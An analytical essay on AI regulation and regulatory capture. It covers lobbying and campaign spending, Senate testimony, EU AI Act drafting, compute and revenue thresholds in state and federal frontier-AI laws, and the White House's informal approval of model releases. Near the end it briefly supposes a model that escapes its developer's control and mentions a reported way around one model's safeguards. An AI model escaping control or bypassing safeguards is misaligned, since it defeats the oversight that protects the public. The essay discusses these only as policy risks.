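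*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for operating licences. Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead so that American values prevail.

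One of Leach's examples is convincing. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's systems couldn't yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but that later ones might help. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification.

Another is much weaker. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the idea from that testimony. Some senators probably arrived with these beliefs, which are also common outside the industry. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but classes only eight of the 21 simply as industry representatives. The others included academics, news executives and former employees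 of AI companies.

Shared beliefs can still affect which laws seem possible. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, dismissed a pause in AI development because he didn't think it would happen. But testimony alone can't show whether companies persuaded him of this.

### Comments to government agencies

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. Some scholars worry that companies can overwhelm officials with technical material, a problem they call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

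Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. A group of 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations.

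This is good evidence that businesses aren't overwhelming officials with research through public comments. It doesn't show that businesses have little influence, because Tran and colleagues couldn't measure how regulators responded. An official might take an unsupported claim from OpenAI more seriously than a well-sourced comment from a university, since OpenAI knows things about its models that outsiders don't. Tran and colleagues also review earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

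The study also leaves out most of the individuals who commented. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 submissions of less than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, because comments that short rarely contain much substance.

### Safety techniques as arguments against oversight

Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use protective technology to influence the law. One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on many people's devices without gathering the raw data in one place. A company that uses it might escape part of a privacy law by arguing that it doesn't collect personal data, even if the finished model can still reveal things about users.

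They make a similar argument about safety tests and alignment techniques, which developers use to make models behave as intended. If a company designs the tests, it can offer them to the government as a voluntary standard, and lawmakers may then see less need for binding rules.

Yew and Judge explain how this can happen, not how often it does. The techniques may also protect people. Federated learning, for instance, leaves less data in one place to steal. A good way to tell whether a safety test supports oversight or replaces it is to ask who can reject the result. If an outside body can repeat the test and demand changes, the company's work makes regulation easier. But when the company both sets and marks the test, the government has roughly the problem Gujarat had when polluters chose their auditors.

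### Spending on lobbyists

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, or more than one for every two members of Congress, Fortune (2026) reported.

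AI developers still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies, but the gap is narrowing. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI spent $560,000 (Axios, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

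These figures don't show what the companies asked for, because a federal lobbying report lists subjects and a total, but not the spending on each subject or which side the company took. Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter of 2026 included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic could have spent most of its $1.97 million lobbying for stricter safety rules, for weaker ones or for limits on selling chips to China. Meta's larger total also covers subjects such as privacy and online safety.

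Spending is a poor measure of success, too. Axios noted in 2025 that Nvidia was winning major decisions in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while both parties were criticising the industry and Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it. The increase might mean that the companies were gaining influence, or that they were losing and feared the bills would pass.

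Records of meetings have a similar weakness, because they can't show whether officials followed the advice they got. One of Wei's interviewees said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with the industry. That is strong evidence of unequal access, but officials also need to learn how the technology works. Records of spending and meetings are therefore not enough on their own to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

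### Campaigns for and against state laws

The industry has spent far more on elections than AI developers have spent on lobbying. Much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections but can't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

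Two networks with opposing aims spent most of the money. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Their $50 million would pay for almost four years of lobbying by Anthropic and OpenAI at their mid-2026 rate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the network's largest donors.

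*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go towards elections. The donation may still free other donors' money for campaigning.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. Bores ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total for both sides is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

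The side that spent more lost the race, and the winner was not an opponent of AI regulation. But Leading the Future may have had a wider aim. Sledge traces its method to a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who supported rules it disliked. A state legislator who sees $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, which would not show up in election results.

Public opinion seems to have limited the money's effect. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Sledge reported that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races by late October, and campaign experts attributed this to the industry's unpopularity. Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. These results fit Culpepper's theory that business does best on subjects most voters ignore, because AI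 was no longer one of them.

Companies can still campaign in state elections, which usually get less press coverage than congressional ones. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a *New York Times* report that Meta had set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI. States have passed most of the American laws that the industry objects to.

### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Andreessen had made a similar argument about AI companies in a 2023 essay, using Yandle's term "bootleggers" for executives who call for regulation and would profit from less competition.

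Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He also said that Anthropic would prefer a national standard to separate state laws.

The law's revenue threshold is a strong argument against the claim about start-ups. Independent safety groups also wanted the law, so Anthropic's support isn't enough to show that the company was responsible for it.

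But the exemption doesn't settle whether Anthropic benefits. Anthropic had already published a safety policy, so the law made competitors do what Anthropic was already doing, much as the former congressional staffer described. A company can also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and profit from rules against the danger, which makes it both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Its public statements won't reveal which motive matters more.

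The draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in 2026 is more useful evidence, because safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill in Congress. If they are right, the draft gives more reason to worry about weak rules than about the strict ones Sacks had in mind.

Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors, so they also have an interest in the outcome. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some capture accusations for this reason. An accusation from someone with a financial interest is no better as evidence than Anthropic's own account of its motives, though the interest doesn't make the accusation false.

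### The accusation against opponents of state laws

Other critics accuse AI companies and investors of trying to avoid rules altogether. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to document and review their most advanced models. The institute argues that large parts of the industry fought the bill as hard as they could, even though it covered very few models.

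Opponents of the bill replied that they objected to its design, not to all regulation. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models. Meta and others feared that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their openly released models. Andreessen Horowitz has argued more generally that start-ups can't afford to follow different AI laws in fifty states, while large companies can.

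This last argument describes a real compliance-cost advantage. It is convincing against a state law that covers every business using AI, but much weaker against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which mainly concern the largest developers.

The effect of overriding state laws also depends on what Congress replaces them with. A national law with strong safety duties could protect people in states that have passed nothing. If Congress replaces state laws with very little, the result would resemble that of the earlier federal rulings on state mortgage laws. Leading the Future's call for a single national law could lead to either outcome, but the group prefers light regulation, which makes the second more likely if it succeeds.

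### Drafts of the EU's rules

Researchers can study influence more closely in Europe, where they can compare some companies' written requests with later drafts of the rules. In June 2023 *TIME* published a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high risk", a category with heavy duties under the planned AI Act. The version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 didn't put them in that category by default. Altman had been publicly calling for AI regulation during this period.

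OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its views. The match between its request and the draft is better evidence of influence than a spending total, but other companies and some governments wanted the same change. The Parliament also added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, so OpenAI did not escape regulation.

Later in 2023 the French start-up Mistral tried to weaken those duties. Two of Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had joined Mistral as a shareholder and adviser and lobbied for a provision exempting the company. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for such models. The final Act kept binding rules but exempted open-source models from some of them unless they posed large-scale risks. Mistral releases many of its models openly, so it got part of what it wanted.

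Companies also helped write the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that model developers had separate workshops with the experts drafting the code. According to an essay that Birhane and colleagues cite, the drafters diluted the code at every stage, until protections for human rights became optional.

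The drafters had good reason to consult the developers, who knew what safety tests cost and whether they worked. But that doesn't explain why assessing risks to human rights became optional while assessing other large-scale risks, such as help with making biological weapons, remained compulsory. Developers may have pushed for the change, or the drafters may have thought the other risks were easier to define and test for. Even if companies captured the code, they didn't all get what they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025 and said it went beyond what the Act required.

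## Who compute thresholds cover and who they leave out

The EU's AI Act, three American state laws and a bill in Congress all use a compute threshold to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. The level of the threshold affects which small firms the rules burden and which dangerous models they miss.

### The lines in current laws and bills

| | Status | Training operations | Money test | Duties that depend on the money test |
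|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Published safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Published safety framework, registration |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Published safety framework, registration, yearly independent audit |
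| FRONTIER Act, middle tier | Bill introduced in July 2026 | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Published safety framework, registration, yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Same bill | 10²⁶ | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | All of the above, plus continuous assessment by an IVO |

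The state entries follow Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the federal ones follow the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

The state laws are nearly identical because New York changed its own. The RAISE Act originally covered only models that cost at least $100 million in compute, plus some smaller models distilled from larger ones (trained on their outputs). Amendments in March 2026 replaced these tests with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls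 mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law mainly requires disclosure, a badly placed threshold may give a company extra paperwork but won't stop it from operating.

In all three states, any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, even if the company's revenue is below $500 million. Some guides miss this, including one from the law firm Akerman, which describes the Illinois law as applying only to companies above that revenue threshold.

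A few invented companies show how the tests combine. "Basic duties" here means the model report and incident reports.

| Invented company | EU | The three states | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that slightly adapts another company's giant model | Light duties at most | None | None |
| Company with $2 billion in yearly revenue and an efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Full duties | None | None |
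| Laboratory that has spent $3 billion, has no revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Full duties | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Company with yearly revenue of $200 million, AI spending of $500 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Full duties | Basic duties | Middle tier |
| Company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, AI spending of $15 billion and a model trained with 10²⁷ operations | Full duties | Full duties | Top tier |

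California's definition, quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used, or intends to use, compute above the threshold. This exempts thousands of small firms that adapt existing models. It also seems to exempt anyone who takes a powerful open model and cheaply removes its safeguards.

The omission of a laboratory with no revenue is stranger, since its model may be as dangerous as any. The bill puts it in the lowest tier because a developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to reach a higher one. A law that required passing either test would cover it.

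### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. A company with 100,000 of these chips would finish in 29 days. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million.

The speed and price are round assumptions, and the total leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. But California's legislators used a similar figure in 2024. Their vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost at least $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

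If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $69 million in two years, $35 million in four and $17 million in six. A start-up with $40 million to spend can't reach the threshold now but could cross it in four years without growing. A law with only a compute threshold would then give it the same duties as Google.

A revenue test prevents this because cheaper chips don't turn a small company into a large one. Inflation weakens the test, but slowly. At 3% a year, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, while the price of the training run would fall by 97%.

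SB 1047's $100 million cost floor, by contrast, would in effect have raised the compute threshold automatically as computing became cheaper. In this example, a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and from then on the law would cover only larger runs.

### How many models and companies

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ operations. CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three such models and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Epoch AI has projected roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵, so it would cover at least as many.

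The count of three (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) is almost certainly too low. It leaves out Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House the month before. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often can't estimate it.

The Center for Data Innovation reads the forecast to mean that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. That matters less for small firms than it seems to. It would be a serious problem for start-ups if the 200 models came from 200 companies, but not if 20 companies made ten each. Estimates of the number of companies are rough. CSIS names only OpenAI and xAI as likely to fall under California's heavier duties, while Akerman expects the same tests to cover perhaps a dozen companies in Illinois.

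### What it costs to comply

Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate of what any of these laws costs a developer. Latham & Watkins expects that companies already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois until its audits begin. The audits are harder to price because few firms have both auditing experience and AI safety expertise, and a shortage of auditors would presumably raise fees.

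Trade groups predict heavy costs for small businesses. The App Association told S&P Global that following many different state laws would disrupt small firms in particular, but conceded that the full economic impact was uncertain. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, argued that the RAISE Act would make it harder for them to build products because of the duties it places on developers of the underlying models. A start-up that rents a model could end up paying part of the developer's compliance costs. But New York dropped the act's audit requirement before it took effect, and a large developer can spread the remaining costs over billions of dollars in sales.

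Suppose, for illustration, that full compliance costs $10 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for a company just above $500 million and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. A company below the line has only the basic duties, or none. The threshold therefore reverses large developers' compliance-cost advantage over small firms, but the largest developers keep that advantage over medium-sized ones. The federal bill's middle tier could be harsher, because it starts at about $17 million of revenue a year, less than twice the assumed cost. But a company in that tier also spends at least $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would add at most 3% to that budget.

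Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will stay just below the thresholds to avoid the duties. This seems unlikely at the $500 million revenue threshold, since few companies would give up growth to save 2%. The compute threshold is easier to avoid. A small developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could trim it by 5% and lose very little. A company planning 10²⁷ would have to cut its run by nine-tenths, and would probably lose far more in sales than it saved on compliance.

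### Capable models below the line

Better algorithms create the opposite problem to cheaper chips, because they let capable models fall below the thresholds. If they keep halving the compute needed for a given level of ability every nine months, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, and no American law in the table would cover it. A revenue test doesn't fix this, and it also exempts capable models from small developers.

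*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an early example of a capable model that a compute threshold could miss. Shortly after the governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which did better on mathematics and programming because it worked through a problem at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at programming, although it was almost certainly below the bill's training-compute threshold. Such a threshold doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering, or reflect the combined ability of hundreds of small models working together.

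Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask which compute a developer should count toward a threshold. A company may use one model to write training material for another, restart a failed run, or try a technique that turns out not to help. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but doesn't specify whether to include the compute used to write training material. Two states could count differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

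Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that if companies could no longer improve models by making the main training stage larger, many more of them might reach the frontier by other methods. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few familiar companies. But the leading companies may use both better methods and more compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any compute threshold set today.

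The threshold is therefore more likely to miss followers than leaders. How much this matters depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. But by the time a small firm can match today's leaders, the public may be better protected, particularly if the leaders' safety reports have given governments some warning.

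Rules could cover models based on direct measurements of their dangerous abilities instead of their compute, and the Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency write such a definition in consultation with industry. The serious drawback, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings legal duties. A compute threshold avoids this problem because skipping a safety test doesn't change how much compute a model used. One compromise is to keep the threshold but let a regulator add particular models below it, as the EU's AI Office can.

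### Who can move the line

Any fixed threshold needs updating, and the companies it covers have the most reason to take part in the revisions. By September 2025, for example, California legislators had raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change who was covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) says they made these and other changes "to address opposition concerns". Technology trade groups were among the bill's opponents.

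The changes don't fit the theory that the largest companies wanted to burden their rivals, because raising the revenue threshold exempted companies that earned between $100 million and $500 million. The lower penalty and lack of audits fit the other kind of capture, in which an industry weakens a rule. But the governor had vetoed the previous bill as too burdensome, so legislators would have had reason to soften this one even without new lobbying.

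California's Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on it. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. If Olson was right about small groups with a lot at stake, companies will have sent most of the detailed ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still lists which companies to cover as a choice California has to make. People who advise on such choices often take jobs with the companies or agencies involved. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and Ball, who was an adviser, has joined OpenAI.

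The FRONTIER Act would give more power to a single official, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. Only Congress could lower them. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to present such a risk, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law's regular duties. The bill would also stop states from filling the gap with their own safety duties.

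There is a reasonable case for letting the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill's lowest tier has no financial test, so it will gradually extend to small firms as computing gets cheaper, unless someone raises the threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses only on a handful of companies and not on start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That will remain true only if the Under Secretary raises the threshold. But the same power could release a large company from the top tier, and adding a revenue test to the lowest tier could protect start-ups without it.

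The European Commission has more freedom because it can amend the EU's threshold as algorithms and chips improve, without a new act of Parliament. This makes it easier to correct a threshold that is too high or too low, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the Commission for as long as the law is in force.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company than the model. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, three times the rate in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. They think officials could track a few large companies more easily than rapidly changing models, so lawmakers would need to update the test less often.

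Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. A developer may fail to protect a secret algorithm from a foreign government, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe separately may be dangerous when the company uses them together. They compare this with banking, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A drugmaker's conduct rarely makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate medicines one at a time.

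Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending test would cover a small model like o1-mini, because OpenAI spends enough to qualify, but not an equally capable model from a company that spends $50 million. It would also replace some disputes about how to count compute with disputes about how to count spending. The FRONTIER Act addresses two of these by including affiliated companies and by counting AI spending however a company records it.

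The bill is only partly a company-based law, because a developer must first use more than 10²⁶ operations. A Michigan bill comes closer to being one. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it has no compute threshold and would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year and have at least one model that cost $5 million or more. Those amounts are low enough to cover much smaller developers than Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind.

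Other critics would focus more on the businesses that use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. That is reasonable, since a bank knows more about its loans than OpenAI does. But rules on using AI cover many more companies, so they could repeat the early effect of the GDPR, when websites dropped small suppliers more often than Google. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for a wide range of uses, including hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the bill's possible reach with a small business advertising a job, although they also say it exempted small businesses.

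### What individuals can enforce

None of these American laws lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. Illinois leaves enforcement entirely to its attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California and New York also rely on their attorneys general. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in could seek up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The EU's Act lets anyone complain to a national authority but doesn't itself entitle them to compensation.

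California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, but only if their work involves managing safety risks. In California, anyone can report an incident to the state, which must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. The FRONTIER Act makes the same distinction. People injured by an AI system might still sue under ordinary law, which the bill would leave in place, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

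### What each mechanism predicts

If regulatory capture is at work, officials will move the thresholds toward what covered companies ask for, even when independent evidence about danger supports the opposite change. California is an unusually good place to test this because its Department of Technology says it may publish all the comments it received, with senders' names, which researchers could compare with its recommendations. The prediction would be wrong if the department and the legislature extended the law to efficient smaller models over the companies' objections. A covered company's support for a law is weaker evidence of capture because it can have other motives. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but it may want to hold back smaller rivals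 or simply to avoid following several different laws.

Capture could also either keep the thresholds low or raise them. A large developer that valued the law as a barrier to its rivals would oppose any increase that exempted them, while one that wanted less regulation would ask for an increase big enough to exempt itself. The Under Secretary's first review would be a good time to find out which outcome large developers want, if the bill passes and their requests become public.

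If avoiding compliance costs gives companies below a threshold an advantage, companies just above it should grow more slowly than similar companies just below it, and some developers should stop just short of 10²⁶ operations. If neither happens, the costs are probably too small to matter. But it will be hard to distinguish a real effect from chance with perhaps a dozen companies above the revenue threshold, and researchers can't look for training runs that stop just short of the compute threshold unless developers disclose their compute.

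Rights transfers should play almost no part in the capture of compute-threshold laws, because these laws give the public no rights to sign away. That would change if a legislature let people claim compensation from developers and also let them waive the claim. Companies could then put the waiver in their terms of service, and most users would probably accept it without reading it.

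## Licensing AI developers and the firms that audit them

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. Since 2023, some AI executives and lawmakers have proposed operating licences that would require it. By late 2026, the main bills in Congress instead proposed licensing the auditors, while the White House had begun deciding informally when companies could release their most powerful models.

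### From licences to registration

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal. Stigler's theory would predict such requests from companies that already lead a market.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, objected to licensing AI in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters originally had to promote fairness and a diversity of voices in return for theirs. Wheeler says the licences made the industry rich enough to have political influence, and that over the years it got those duties weakened or removed while keeping the licences. He expected an AI licence to become the same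 kind of "golden ticket".

Radio is an imperfect comparison. The FCC has to turn applicants away because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, while no physical limit restricts the number of safe AI models. But the Civil Aeronautics Board refused every new airline even though no physical limit required it to. The danger comes from letting an agency consider whether a market needs another company, and a law could forbid agencies from considering this.

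Wheeler also argued that licences would miss open models, which anyone can download and change. He compared these models to pirate radio stations. This partly weakens his first objection, because a licence is worth less to its holder if customers can switch to a free model. Both objections can hold only if open models are good enough to do harm but not good enough to win many customers. That is possible, since a fraudster can use a less capable model than a bank needs. Wheeler accepted the rest of Altman's idea, a specialised agency with enforceable standards, but wanted the standards to apply to everyone.

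Later bills would require less of developers. None of the main proposals since 2024 closely resembles that year's bill, which would have required a permit before training. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor, but they would not need permission to release a model.

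The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, looks slightly more like a licence. Under the U.S. House text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. But the statement covers only details such as the company's names, addresses and main owners, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it. A company that never filed would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. The requirement is therefore a form of registration and would do almost nothing to keep newcomers out.

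Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in June, calling for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. The comparison is also kinder to Amodei than Sacks presumably intended, because a driving-licence office may be slow, but it passes anyone who can drive, regardless of whether more drivers are needed.

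### How the White House came to approve releases

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models. The order said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, barring foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. According to Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models off for everyone. Fable returned some weeks later, after private negotiations, with safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models.

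OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news". Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for future releases, but did not publish it.

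*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches much the same conclusion. He dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but thinks the White House's system may be worse, because that agency has to decide on technical grounds and companies can challenge its decisions.

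Both critics complain that developers don't know what would make a model safe enough, that the public doesn't see the government's reasons, and that a president could punish disfavoured companies. The last worry has some basis, since the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months over whether to label the company a supply-chain risk. That dispute doesn't prove that the export controls were retaliation, and the Center for American Progress accepts that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

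There is a good case for giving officials some power to stop a model. If a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, a later fine won't undo the damage, and much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the release. A developer that wrongly loses a few weeks of sales can usually recover. But this argument supports a short emergency order much better than routine approval of every release, which would delay many harmless models to catch a few dangerous ones.

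The Center wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Londoño also wants a law, with firm limits on regulators' power and clear criteria that apply only to significant risks.

### Who gains from unpublished criteria

A company with staff in Washington can ask officials what they want, while a newcomer has to guess. Delay also hurts a newcomer more. OpenAI could keep selling its older models while it waited to release GPT-5.6, but a start-up with one product might have no income until the government approved it.

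The partners who received GPT-5.6 early had almost two weeks with it before their competitors. That is a small advantage for one release, but longer delays could make it valuable. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules outsiders could not easily find out.

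Rivals might benefit too. Londoño reports that another private company had raised the claims about a way around Fable's safeguards. Reporting a real weakness serves the public, but a company could also exaggerate one to delay a competitor, and the difference is hard to tell without a published standard.

Even so, the system doesn't look like something incumbents planned. The first two companies it delayed were Anthropic and OpenAI, and a developer with a model well behind theirs would probably escape review. The government seems to have gained more than any company. Abbott and colleagues would count this as capture, since their definition includes a regulator that dominates the companies it oversees, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that an industry had intended it.

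Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable, because a developer that knew them all could train its model to pass them. The government could still publish which dangers it tests for, how a company can appeal and how long a decision may take.

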